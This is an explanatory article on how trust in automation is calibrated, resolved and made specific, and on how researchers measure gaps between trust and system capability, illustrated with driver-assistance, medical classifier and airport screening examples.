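# Calibration, resolution and specificity of trust in automation

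## What the four dimensions mean and where they came from

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, usually doing work that a person did before. Examples include autopilots, medical image classifiers and driver-assistance functions in cars. People who use these systems rarely understand them completely and cannot check everything they do, so they rely partly on trust.

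Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call trust in a system appropriate when it fits the system's capability, meaning how well the system performs a stated function under stated conditions. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on psychology, sociology and organisational research, divided this fit into calibration, resolution, functional specificity and temporal specificity. Calibration is how well the level of trust matches the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust varies with differences in performance. Functional specificity is how closely trust follows the capability of particular functions, and temporal specificity is how closely it follows capability at particular moments.

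A bad fit can lead to misuse or disuse. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined misuse in 1997 as inappropriate reliance on automation. For example, when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse is the rejection of automation that could have helped. Some of the paper-mill operators whom Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988, for example, refused automated controllers and so undermined their benefits.

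Experts are prone to both. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite pilots who blame their own monitoring failures on excessive trust in the autopilot, and operators who quietly disable a device they distrust when company policy requires them to use it. Misuse and disuse are behaviours, however, and trust is only one of their causes. Lee and See took care to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from behaviour.

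### Trust, belief, intention and reliance

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. For example, a car might have adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down to keep a gap from the vehicle ahead, and lane keeping, which steers to hold the car between the painted lines. The question of trust arises only when the driver depends on a function, so it doesn't arise for lane keeping if the driver always leaves it switched off.

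Earlier writers had used the word "trust" for several different things. Some meant an expectation, such as that another person will keep a promise. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, whose 1995 definition was the most widely used when Lee and See wrote, meant a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Others meant the state of being vulnerable, which a person enters by acting.

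Lee and See distinguished these using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. For example, a driver may believe that lane keeping has held the car in its lane on every motorway trip so far. Trust is the driver's favourable evaluation of the function based on that belief. The driver then intends to switch it on after the next junction, and reliance begins only when the driver does so. In heavy traffic, the driver may be too busy to switch the function on and keep steering by hand, even though their trust has not changed.

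Many things besides trust can affect whether people rely on automation. Lee and See list workload, the operator's awareness of the situation, self-confidence, lack of time, and the effort of engaging the automation, which can outweigh the benefit. Self-confidence has been studied the most. Lewis and colleagues report research in which only the difference between people's trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves predicted reliance, although later researchers who used a higher level of automation did not find a similar result. A driver who trusts lane keeping a good deal but trusts their own steering more will leave it off, and an observer would be wrong to infer distrust from that.

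*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information helped people match their confidence to the system's reliability, but it did little to change their willingness to take the advice. A researcher who had recorded only behaviour would have missed the effect on confidence.

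Not everyone accepts that trust is a useful concept. Lewis and colleagues note that most research on automation relates a system's reliability directly to how much people use it, often without measuring trust at all. Adding trust as an intermediate variable is useful only if it improves the prediction of use. They also cite critics who dismiss trust in automation as an unfalsifiable "folk model", an everyday notion that covers too many different effects to explain any of them. This criticism has some force against studies that infer trust from use and then cite that trust to explain the use, but much less against studies that measure the two separately and find that they diverge, as Bauhs and Cooke did.

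Researchers still use the term "appropriate trust" loosely. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition of it and describe frequent confusion with appropriate reliance. In *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, for example, Ingram (2023) treats trust mainly as people's willingness to keep using and relying on a system, which Lee and See would class as an intention. Anyone reading that people's trust was or was not appropriate therefore has to check whether the researchers measured trust itself, an intention to rely on the system, or actual reliance.

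### Muir and the aim of calibration

In 1975, Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern people's relations with automation much as it governs their relations with each other. Bonnie Muir developed this idea into a theory in papers published in 1987 and 1994, adapting two existing accounts of trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described trust as the expectations that things will go on behaving as they have, that the other party is technically competent, and that it will honour its duty to put one's interests first. John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna, who studied close relationships, had described how the grounds of trust shift as a relationship matures. People first judge whether a partner is predictable, then whether they are dependable, and end with something closer to faith.

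The progression applies fairly naturally to machines. The owner of a new car first notices whether the cruise control brakes when expected, then comes to see it as dependable, and in time assumes that it will cope with new situations. That last step goes beyond the owner's evidence, so it is an obvious point at which trust could exceed the system's capability. The order may differ for machines, though. Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that faith predicts trust in automation better early in the relationship than late. In experiments reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray found that models of trust between people captured some important aspects of trust in machines, and that operators based their trust ratings mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

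What later writers took from Muir above all was an aim. People should not place too little trust in a machine that works well or too much in one that is faulty, so a designer should try to calibrate trust, and has no reason to raise or lower it for its own sake. Ingram summarises the four recommendations that she made in 1987:

- Help users perceive how trustworthy the system is, by teaching them how it works and by making its decisions easier to interpret.
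- Adjust the standard against which users judge it, by stating its limits and its reliability so that they expect neither too much nor too little.
- Improve users' ability to allocate work between themselves and the machine, with the human holding clearly greater authority over decisions.
- Find the particular causes of poor calibration, such as a mistaken belief about the system, and correct them in training.

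All four dimensions could lower trust as easily as raise it. They also depend heavily on understanding. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) cite Muir for the idea of an accurate mental model, a working picture of the system that lets the operator understand and predict its behaviour.

In 1994 Muir also advised organisations to introduce automation carefully and limit its early errors, because mistrust that forms then can be hard to change. Muir added that distrust is particularly persistent when a system that people used to trust has let them down. One possible reason is the feedback loop between trust and reliance in Lee and See's model, in which people rely on the automation, observe how it performs, revise their beliefs and adjust their trust. A driver who stops using lane keeping after a bad experience no longer sees it succeed, and so has little evidence for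 revising that judgement. A driver who trusts it too much keeps using it and can still observe how it performs, but may discover its limits through an accident.

People who trust automation readily may be less prone to misuse it than one would expect. Lee and See report a study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) scored people on their general tendency towards complacency about automation, then had them watch for failures in an automated system of constant reliability. The high scorers detected 53.4% of the failures and the low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to both good and bad performance. The finding is a reason to be wary of any assessment that measures only how much people trust.

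De Visser and colleagues (2018) objected that research has focused too much on calibration. According to Ingram, they think this focus treats autonomous systems as tools when some will act more like teammates, and they want more work on how a system can repair trust after a failure, for instance by apologising or explaining. Yet their scheme also includes actions that dampen trust when a success has raised it too far, so the system helps to keep trust at the right level, which is still Muir's aim.

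### The step from calibration to resolution

Mehrotra and colleagues credit Lee and Moray (1994) with what became the standard definition of calibration, the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capability. This definition compares the level of trust with the level of capability. But a system's capability varies, and a person can judge its usual level correctly and still barely notice when it gets better or worse.

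Such a person lacks resolution, which Lee and See define as "how precisely a judgment of trust differentiates levels of automation capability". They take the idea from a paper by Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman, which they date to 1999 in the printed version of *Trust in automation* and to 1998 in the manuscript. They cite Muir, and Lee and Moray, for calibration, but nobody for the two kinds of specificity, so those definitions appear to be their own.

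People seem to differ in resolution. Lee and See mention several studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while others' changed little under the same conditions. An average over the whole group would hide this difference.

### Lee and See's four definitions

Lee and See define calibration as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Neither term implies a strong feeling. Suppose cruise control keeps a safe gap in 97 of every 100 encounters with slower traffic, but a driver estimates 85. The driver distrusts the function in this technical sense, even while thinking well of it.

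Lee and See illustrate the idea with a graph that has capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated along a diagonal line, where it matches capability. They label the region above the line as overtrust and link it to misuse, and they label the region below as distrust and link it to disuse. In the caption, they write that overtrust and distrust "may" lead to misuse and disuse. This is the better wording because, on their own account, a person can overtrust a system and never use it.

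The same graph shows resolution, which is good when a range of capability corresponds to an equal range of trust, and poor when large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. Suppose lane keeping handles 98 of 100 bends on a freshly painted motorway, 80 on an ordinary main road and 40 on a road where the paint has worn away. If a driver's trust on the three roads is 80, 75 and 70, a 58-point range of capability corresponds to a 10-point range of trust. On the graph, this driver's trust is a nearly flat line that crosses the diagonal, with distrust on the motorway and overtrust on the worn road.

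Another driver might trust the same function at 78, 60 and 20. This driver distinguishes the three roads correctly but falls 20 points short on each, so resolution is good and calibration is poor. The remedy also differs, because this driver already knows where the function is weak and only needs to hear that it is better than it seems. The definition of good resolution in the text covers this driver. The graph's label, a range of capability that maps onto "the same range of trust", could be read as excluding this driver, because the two ranges start and end at different values. The text's definition is more useful because it lets an assessor find one fault without the other. Neither wording specifies that trust should rise with capability. A driver who trusted lane keeping most on the worn road would also spread trust over a wide range, but would be worse off than one who trusted it equally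 on all three roads.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of what a person trusts. Functional specificity concerns functions, subfunctions and modes. When it is high, a person's trust in each of these reflects what that one can do; when it is low, trust reflects the capability of the whole system. Suppose cruise control succeeds in 95 cases out of 100 and lane keeping in 65. A driver with high functional specificity trusts cruise control much more than lane keeping, while one with low functional specificity judges the car as a whole and trusts both as if each succeeded in about 80 cases out of 100.

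Trust can be divided more finely still. Cruise control may follow moving traffic very well but respond badly to a stationary vehicle, and a driver could trust it to the right degree overall without knowing this. The driver could not learn it from a single reliability figure for the whole car. Lee and See's larger diagram of the trust process lists the levels of detail at which people can have information about automation: system, function, subfunction and mode. They suggest that high functional specificity may require information at each level.

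Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the automation's capability, rather than only the long-term trend. Some of these changes develop over time. For example, a film of dirt builds up on a car's camera over a week, lane keeping begins to wander, and the driver's trust drops after the first few failures. Lee and See also include the adjustments that people should make when the situation changes. For example, lane keeping becomes less capable as soon as rain begins or the car leaves the motorway for a road with worn markings, even though the system itself has not changed.

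Readers easily miss this part of the definition. A driver can adjust trust to a slow decline by reacting to failures as they happen. To adjust to a change of situation in time, the driver has to lower trust before anything has gone wrong. A record of past performance may not help if the driver has never met these conditions, but knowing how the function works does. Lee and See distinguish information about a system's performance (what it does) from information about its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A driver who knows that lane keeping depends on a camera finding painted lines can expect trouble under snow on the first day of winter, but could not predict it just from knowing that the function has worked for six months.

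### How the dimensions overlap

The four dimensions are not independent. Resolution is how well trust distinguishes levels of capability, and those levels must differ between functions, moments or situations. Trusting cruise control more than lane keeping when it is the more capable of the two is resolution across functions. Trusting lane keeping less in the rain is resolution across situations. The two kinds of specificity largely describe where trust varies, and resolution describes how much it varies compared with the real differences in capability.

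Some cases still fall under resolution or specificity but not both. A driver who trusts cruise control at 82 and lane keeping at 78, when their capabilities are 95 and 65, distinguishes the two functions and ranks them correctly but underestimates the difference between them, so the fault is mostly one of resolution. If both functions succeeded in 80 cases out of 100, a driver who trusted "the car" at 80 would give the same answers as a driver who had judged each function on its own merits, and only a change in one of the functions would distinguish the two drivers.

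The definition of specificity is also somewhat loose. Suppose a driver has heard a rumour about lane keeping and distrusts only that function, although it works perfectly well. The driver's trust fits Lee and See's general definition because it attaches to a particular component, but it doesn't fit their account of high functional specificity, which requires trust to reflect what each function can actually do. The stricter reading suits anyone judging whether trust is appropriate, because treating functions differently is no improvement on treating them alike if the distinction doesn't match a real difference in the system.

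Calibration also depends on specificity. Lee and See write that high functional and temporal specificity make it more likely that trust will match the capability of a particular element at a particular time. If cruise control has a capability of 95 and lane keeping 65, the average is 80, so a driver who trusts both at 80 is well calibrated towards the car as a whole but distrusts cruise control by 15 points and overtrusts lane keeping by 15. All three descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on what the driver is about to hand over to the car. An assessor has to establish that, along with the road and the weather, before comparing trust with capability is of much use.

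## Measuring calibration: putting trust and capability on one scale

Measuring calibration requires a score for the system's capability, a score for a person's trust in it, and a way to compare them. The simplest comparison is the trust gap, which is trust minus capability, with both on a scale from 0 to 100. A positive gap means overtrust and a negative gap means distrust. The result depends heavily on which measures of trust and capability the assessor uses.

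### What counts as capability

Overall accuracy is the easiest figure to obtain. Suppose 50% of the bends a driver meets are on motorways, where lane keeping handles 98% of them. Another 40% are on ordinary main roads, where it handles 80%, and 10% are on roads with worn paint, where it handles 40%. Its overall accuracy is then 85%, so a driver who trusts it at 70% has a gap of −15 points, which is distrust. On the worn roads alone, the gap is +30 points, which is overtrust. Overall accuracy may help someone decide whether to buy the car, but it is a poor predictor of whether lane keeping will handle the next bend. It also changes with the mix of roads, so a manufacturer's figure may not hold for a particular driver.

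Measuring accuracy separately for each function prevents the successes of cruise control from inflating the accuracy score for lane keeping. This requires enough test cases for each function. The assessor must also ask about trust in each function, because it makes little sense to subtract the accuracy of lane keeping from a rating of trust in the whole car.

Accuracy under present conditions comes closest to what a user needs. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that drivers' trust should match the system's reliability in the current situation, and that a driver's trust may be well matched in some situations and badly matched in others. They add that researchers have not agreed on when a situation starts and ends for a driver, or on how similar two situations must be to count as one. Narrow definitions leave few cases to measure, so an accuracy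 figure for worn lane markings at night in the rain might come from only six bends.

An assessor could also measure capability relative to the person's own performance. A system that is right 80% of the time is worth using for someone who is right 70% of the time alone, but perhaps not for someone who is right 95% of the time. This comparison matters for judging reliance but is less suitable for judging trust, because the same trust in the same system would then be appropriate for one person and excessive for another. Lee and See's definition refers only to what the automation can do.

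Most experimenters set capability themselves instead of measuring it. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers and found few that held capability fixed or measured it. Chen and colleagues, for example, varied capability by giving participants systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. De Visser and colleagues lowered one system's reliability from 100% to 67%, then to 50% and then to 0%.

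This gives the researcher an exact figure, but participants may not see enough outputs to work it out. If a system is right 80% of the time and its errors occur at random, about one user in nine will see no error in the first ten outputs. If such a user rates their trust at 95, the gap is +15, but the rating is fairly reasonable given the evidence they had.

A single accuracy figure also gives all errors equal weight, even though some affect users' trust more than others. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study in which false alarms lowered perceived trustworthiness more than missed detections did. Users may therefore trust two equally accurate systems differently. An assessor with only the accuracy figures would have to call at least one of those levels of trust miscalibrated, even if the users were responding to a real difference in how much the errors harmed them.

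### What stands for trust

AI researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate their agreement with 12 statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust. Using several statements reduces the effect of a careless answer to any one of them, and a standard questionnaire lets researchers compare studies.

A single number may not summarize the answers to the questionnaire. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. The answers fit two scales acceptably, one for trust and one for distrust, but did not fit a single scale. "Distrust" here means active suspicion rather than trust that falls short of capability.

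The scoring method can change whether a user's trust appears to exceed the system's capability. Suppose that, after conversion to a 0 to 100 scale, a user averages 70 on the trust statements and 50 on the distrust statements. Scoring only the trust statements gives 70, while reversing the distrust statements and averaging all 12 gives about 62. If the system's capability is 65, the user overtrusts it on the first scoring and distrusts it on the second. Walker and colleagues doubt that there are two scales, since people may just respond differently to negatively worded statements, but even then the wording would affect the score.

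A single rating from 0 to 100 takes a few seconds, so a researcher can repeat it during a task without much disruption. But the researcher can't check the rating against answers to related questions, and two people may mean different things by 70. Walker and colleagues recommend single ratings only when there is no alternative.

Researchers can instead ask people to estimate reliability, such as how many of the next 100 bends lane keeping will handle. The estimate is in the same unit as capability, so subtracting one from the other is meaningful. But in Lee and See's framework, such an estimate is a belief and not yet trust.

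Behavioural measures of trust do not depend on people's insight into their own attitudes. Researchers record how often people follow advice, hand over a task or check on the automation. Walker and colleagues cite a driving study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between reported trust and how often drivers monitored the system. But reliance depends on more than trust, and some systems offer little behaviour to record. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, can do little except take over, whereas someone using a decision aid can accept or reject each suggestion.

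*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes much research for still recording trust as one global self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability. Any of these measures can contribute to an assessment of calibration, but none is sufficient by itself.

### From two figures to a gap

Suppose four drivers rate their trust in lane keeping on main roads, where its capability is 80. Their ratings are 60, 70, 90 and 100, so their gaps are −20, −10, +10 and +20. The signed mean gap is the average of these numbers, which is 0. The mean absolute gap is the average after dropping the minus signs, which is 15.

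Both figures are correct. The signed gap of zero shows that the group as a whole leans towards neither overtrust nor distrust, while the absolute gap shows that a typical driver's trust is noticeably too high or too low. A designer who saw only the signed gap might conclude that drivers needed no help, although one of the four expects the function never to fail.

A calibration curve needs more data: many judgements about separate cases, each of which turns out right or wrong. The researcher groups the cases by how much trust the person placed in them, calculates the share in each group that were right, and plots that share against trust. With perfect calibration, the points lie on a diagonal line. Suppose a doctor uses an image classifier and says how likely each of 100 outputs is to be right:

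| Trust in the output | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 28 | 70% | −10 |
| 80 | 40 | 32 | 80% | 0 |
| 95 | 20 | 16 | 80% | +15 |

Expected calibration error summarises the curve in one number. It is the average size of the gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |average trust − share right|

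The weighted mean absolute gap here is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 15, or 7 points. The doctor's average trust is 75 and the classifier's overall accuracy is 76, so the signed mean gap is only −1. The doctor trusts the outputs rated 60 too little and those rated 95 too much, and these errors nearly cancel in the signed mean.

Expected calibration error depends on how the researcher groups the cases, and estimates from small groups are unreliable. With 20 outputs, of which 80% were right, the standard error is about 9 points, so chance could account for much of the 15-point gap. Random variation also tends to inflate the calibration error, because absolute gaps cannot cancel out. A doctor who gave every output a 76 would have an error of zero without distinguishing good outputs from bad ones, so researchers also need to measure resolution.

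### How published studies measure calibration

Few of the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed calculate anything like these figures. The papers were published between 1992 and 2023 and came from an initial set of more than 1,000. A paper qualified only if it assessed trust, defined the system's ability, and related the two. A study that only compared trust with and without an explanation did not qualify, because a rise in trust is an improvement only if the system is capable enough to justify it. Many healthcare papers did not qualify because they aimed to raise trust regardless of what the system could do, and only two medical papers remained.

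The most common method among the 96 surveyed studies was to compare trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one. If people trusted the better system significantly more, the researchers treated their trust as calibrated. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this is only a relative measure. Suppose people rate a 60% reliable system at 80 and a 90% reliable system at 85. With enough participants, the difference will be statistically significant, but people trust the weaker system 20 points too much and the stronger one 5 points too little. Some of the surveyed studies did find this pattern of too much trust in unreliable systems and too little in reliable ones.

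Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and capability. Wischnewski and colleagues prefer this method because it relates the two quantities directly, but they say researchers should define overtrust and distrust before collecting data, for instance by using pre-tests. These definitions matter because adding 20 points to every trust rating would leave the correlation unchanged. A correlation mainly shows whether trust rises with capability, which is closer to resolution than to calibration.

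Another 18 papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. Jensen and colleagues, for example, asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in images, either by checking each image themselves or by delegating it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images a person should delegate at a given level of reliability. In one case, delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating 10 counted as distrust. This method identifies the direction of the error, but someone who delegates 18 images may just want less work, which would be over-reliance without overtrust.

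A report that some display or training "improved calibration" may therefore mean only that people learned to distinguish a good system from a bad one more clearly, even if they still overtrusted both. Wischnewski and colleagues also found no field studies and few studies that recruited experts.

### A running gap, and judgements without a measured system

For *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that kept running estimates of the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, and subtracted the second from the first after each step. If the gap exceeded a threshold, the chatbot displayed a warning. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, across 144 recorded steps.

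The trust estimate depended mostly on whether the user accepted each answer, and less on ratings. The capability estimate came from an observer, who marked good and bad events and judged how serious they were. Some of the bad events were flaws planted by the researchers. On a 0 to 100 scale, the thresholds were 6 points for legal tasks, 7 for financial tasks and 8 for hiring.

Ding and colleagues set the chatbot's initial capability at 92.5, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Initial trust, measured by questionnaire, ranged from 54 to about 75, so all 15 sessions began in distrust before anyone had used the chatbot. They attribute this distrust to a measurement mismatch, since the benchmark did not measure performance on the participants' tasks. They also report that they did not reverse-score the questionnaire items on privacy concern and risk aversion,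 so more worried participants received higher trust scores.

The order of the calculations also created false gaps. In one legal session, the gap jumped to +38 because the observer recorded a flaw before the participant had seen the answer. At the next step, the participant's trust fell and the gap narrowed to +16.

The thresholds also didn't work as planned. Ding and colleagues had set the lowest one for legal tasks, where the risk was highest, so that the program would respond most readily there. But the gap exceeded the threshold on 64% of legal steps, compared with 69% of hiring steps and 82% of financial steps, because the gaps in the legal sessions were smaller. They now propose basing capability on the current class of task, or leaving the user's calibration undefined until enough evidence has accumulated. Because the study had so few participants, it is better evidence about the method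 than about users.

Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, measured calibration by self-report, without measuring the systems' capability. Each of the 342 AI users surveyed in South Korea chose a system they had used and rated whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. People with higher trust also rated their calibration higher (standardised coefficient 0.63), and those who rated their calibration higher reported relying on the system more.

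Rehman calls this perceived calibration and acknowledges that people who trust a system may simply feel confident in their trust, even when it is excessive. This is a serious limitation for an assessor, because people who overtrust a system usually don't know it and can give the same answers as people whose trust is right. Rehman also did not record which type of system each person had in mind, so nobody could check the answers later.

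Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, also label people's trust without measuring a system's capability. They analysed 938 responses to short videos about facial recognition for policing and biometric payments, using a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. They propose calling scores up to 2.30 undertrust and scores of 3.61 or more overtrust. They based these cut-offs on how people described their own trust and on their view that moderate trust is usually best. They say the ranges are only a starting point and depend on context. But a score of 3.8 could be too high for a poor system and too low for an excellent one, so the labels cannot mean overtrust or undertrust in Lee and See's sense.

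### Do trust and reliability share a unit?

A more basic objection to the trust gap is that a trust score of 70 is not a count of anything, whereas 70% reliability means that 70 of 100 outputs are right. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that trust and capability cannot be compared directly because they lie on different underlying scales.

Whether trust appears too high or too low can depend on how a researcher converts a questionnaire answer. Ding and colleagues converted initial ratings on a seven-point scale by subtracting one and dividing by six, so a rating of 5 became 67 out of 100. Dividing the same rating by seven would give 71. If the system's capability is 69, the first method indicates slight distrust and the second indicates slight overtrust. The two scores differ by nearly 5 points, not much less than the 6-point threshold for legal tasks. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that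 nobody has independently validated that their two scales are comparable.

One way to put trust and capability on the same scale is to ask people for probabilities. If a driver expects lane keeping to handle 70 of the next 100 bends and it handles 85, the gap of −15 has a clear meaning. But this method measures expected reliability, and trust may include more than that. A driver could make the same estimate for a quiet road and a cliff road but feel much less willing to depend on the function beside the cliff. Wischnewski and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether the stakes affect trust. In one study, more severe consequences lowered perceived trustworthiness, while another found no effect on trust.

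Another reply is to compare changes instead of levels. If a system gets worse and people's trust in it falls, researchers can tell that trust moved in the right direction without needing a common unit. But they cannot tell whether trust was too high to begin with. They also cannot tell whether it fell far enough, because that again requires deciding how many points of trust correspond to a point of reliability.

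Asking people for probabilities is the better way to report the gap between trust and capability in percentage points. A questionnaire can still help, because it may pick up reluctance or enthusiasm that the probability estimate misses, but its score should be reported separately from the gap, not used to calculate it.

### Is matching trust to capability the right aim?

John Lee, co-author of the 2004 review, later joined Erin Chiou in arguing that calibration is too narrow an aim. They say research on calibration neglects outcomes such as cooperation and resilience, as well as the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation. They want designers to support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to the person and the situation. Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, similarly argue that interactive AI is hard to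 fit into the older picture of a human supervising a machine on a well-defined task.

The argument is strongest where capability depends on the interaction. An assistant that asks what a vague request means will do better work for a user who answers than for one who doesn't. The assistant therefore has no single capability for the user's trust to match, and improving the exchange may help more than correcting the user's estimate of the assistant's capability.

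Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, explain that calibration requires someone who can say which outputs are correct, a stable standard for judging the system, and goals and options that are settled in advance. They describe a hiker who asks an AI system for advice as a storm approaches. The system correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The recommendation was accurate and the hiker was right to believe it, but neither fact shows that following it was a good decision.

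A defender of calibration can reply that capability need not be fixed. Temporal specificity already allows capability to vary with conditions, so it covers a system that performs better when the user answers its questions. Responsiveness also needs a check, because a system might adapt smoothly to its users and still leave them trusting it far too much. Only comparing their trust with the system's capability would reveal this.

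Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, take up the criticism from Chiou and John Lee but keep calibration and extend it to more of the reasons people trust machines. Workers, for example, tend to assume that a machine's designers meant to keep them safe, even if the designers never considered safety. This belief about the machine's purpose can be mistaken, just as a belief about its accuracy can. The extension makes the problem of units worse, however, because there is no obvious way to express designers' intentions as a percentage.

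In the hiker's case, a defender of calibration could say that the assessor chose the wrong capability, because the system was good at finding the shortest path and the hiker needed a safe one. Over many trips, a researcher could record how often the system's advice led to injury and compare that with what hikers expected. This answer works if hikers agree on what they want and the researcher can record whether they got it. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for such well-defined problems. But if people are still working out their goals, and the advice changes those goals, the researcher has no settled standard for calculating the gap between trust and capability.

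## Measuring resolution: does trust separate better from worse performance?

Resolution covers a person's ability to tell good performance from bad. The trust gap does not show this ability, even when people agree on their goals and researchers have put trust and capability on one scale. In practice, "resolution" has two meanings. Some measures record how far trust moves when capability changes, while others record how consistently trust moves in the right direction. A person can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

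### Amount and consistency

Suppose four airport security officers each work with four versions of an aid that marks weapons in X-ray images of luggage. The versions are right on 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of images, and the officers rate their trust in each from 0 to 100:

| Officer | 60% version | 70% version | 80% version | 90% version | Slope | Spread ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
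| Anna | 72 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 65 | 55 | 95 | 85 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Carla | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| David | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.00 |

The slope is the number of points by which trust rises, on average, when capability rises by one point. A researcher finds it by fitting a straight line to the ratings:

Slope = sum of (capability − mean capability) × (trust − mean trust) ÷ sum of (capability − mean capability)²

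For Anna, the capabilities differ from their mean by −15, −5, 5 and 15, and her ratings differ from their mean by −3, −1, 1 and 3. The products of these paired differences add up to 100 and the squares of the capability differences add up to 500, so the slope is 0.2. Her trust rises by only one point for every five points of capability.

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of trust divided by the standard deviation of capability. It is the same whether trust rises or falls with capability, so Carla and David both have a ratio of 1.0, even though David trusts the worst version most.

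The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the ratings follow a straight line, however steep the line is. Anna's ratings lie exactly on a rising line, so her correlation is 1 even though the line is nearly flat.

A simple equation connects the three measures:

Slope = correlation × spread ratio

Ben's slope is therefore 0.71 × 1.41, or 1.0, the same as Carla's. But Ben trusts the 70% version less than the 60% version, and the 80% version more than the 90% version. His ratings vary too much and are partly in the wrong order. These two faults cancel out in the slope, so a researcher who reported only the slope would miss both.

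Anna's ratings show poor resolution in Lee and See's sense because they change little with performance. She still ranks the four versions correctly, which is enough if she only has to choose the best one. But if she has to decide how many images to check herself, she will check the 60% version hardly more than the 90% version and miss many of the 60% version's errors.

Calibration measures would not distinguish Anna from Ben. Both have a mean trust of 75, which equals the mean capability, and the mean absolute gap is 8 points for Anna and 10 for Ben. Anna needs to learn that the versions differ more in capability than she thinks, whereas Ben needs to learn which versions are more capable.

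A slope can also be too steep. When people rate trust as the percentage of outputs they expect to be right, the ideal slope is 1. If an officer's trust fell by 20 points whenever capability fell by 10, the slope would be 2, and the officer would soon distrust an aid that had become only slightly worse.

No particular slope is ideal for questionnaire data, because the slope, like the trust gap, depends on how the researcher converts the answers. The correlation stays the same if the researcher shifts or stretches the scale.

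Correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how widely the researcher varied capability. Suppose Ben made errors of the same size with versions that were right on 72%, 74%, 76% and 78% of images. His slope would still be 1.0, but his correlation would fall from 0.71 to 0.20, because the errors would be large compared with the differences between versions. Correlations from two studies are therefore comparable only if capability varied by a similar amount in both.

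### Matching the measure to the study

To calculate a slope, spread ratio or correlation for one person, a researcher needs measurements of that person's trust at several levels of capability. Many calibration studies cannot provide these measurements. Of the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, 49 gave each participant only one version of the experiment, 25 gave every participant all the versions, and 22 combined the two approaches.

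If each participant uses only one system, the researcher can still calculate a group slope by comparing people who used a better system with people who used a worse one. But a group slope of 0.5 could mean either that everyone adjusts half as much as they should or that half the people adjust fully and the rest not at all. A designer would need a different remedy in each case.

Two levels of capability are enough to calculate a person's slope but not to assess consistency, because two points always lie on a straight line. Unless the person gives the same rating twice, the correlation can only be 1 or −1.

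Even with four levels, chance can produce a high correlation. If an officer's ratings were random draws from a normal distribution, unrelated to capability, the correlation across four versions would still reach Ben's 0.71 about one time in seven. Researchers can reduce this problem by using more levels or collecting several ratings at each level.

Having every participant use all the systems also has a drawback. Wischnewski and colleagues note that this design makes participants more aware of what the researcher is varying. Someone who uses a 90% reliable aid straight after a 60% reliable one may notice a difference they would have missed in ordinary work, so the study may overstate their resolution.

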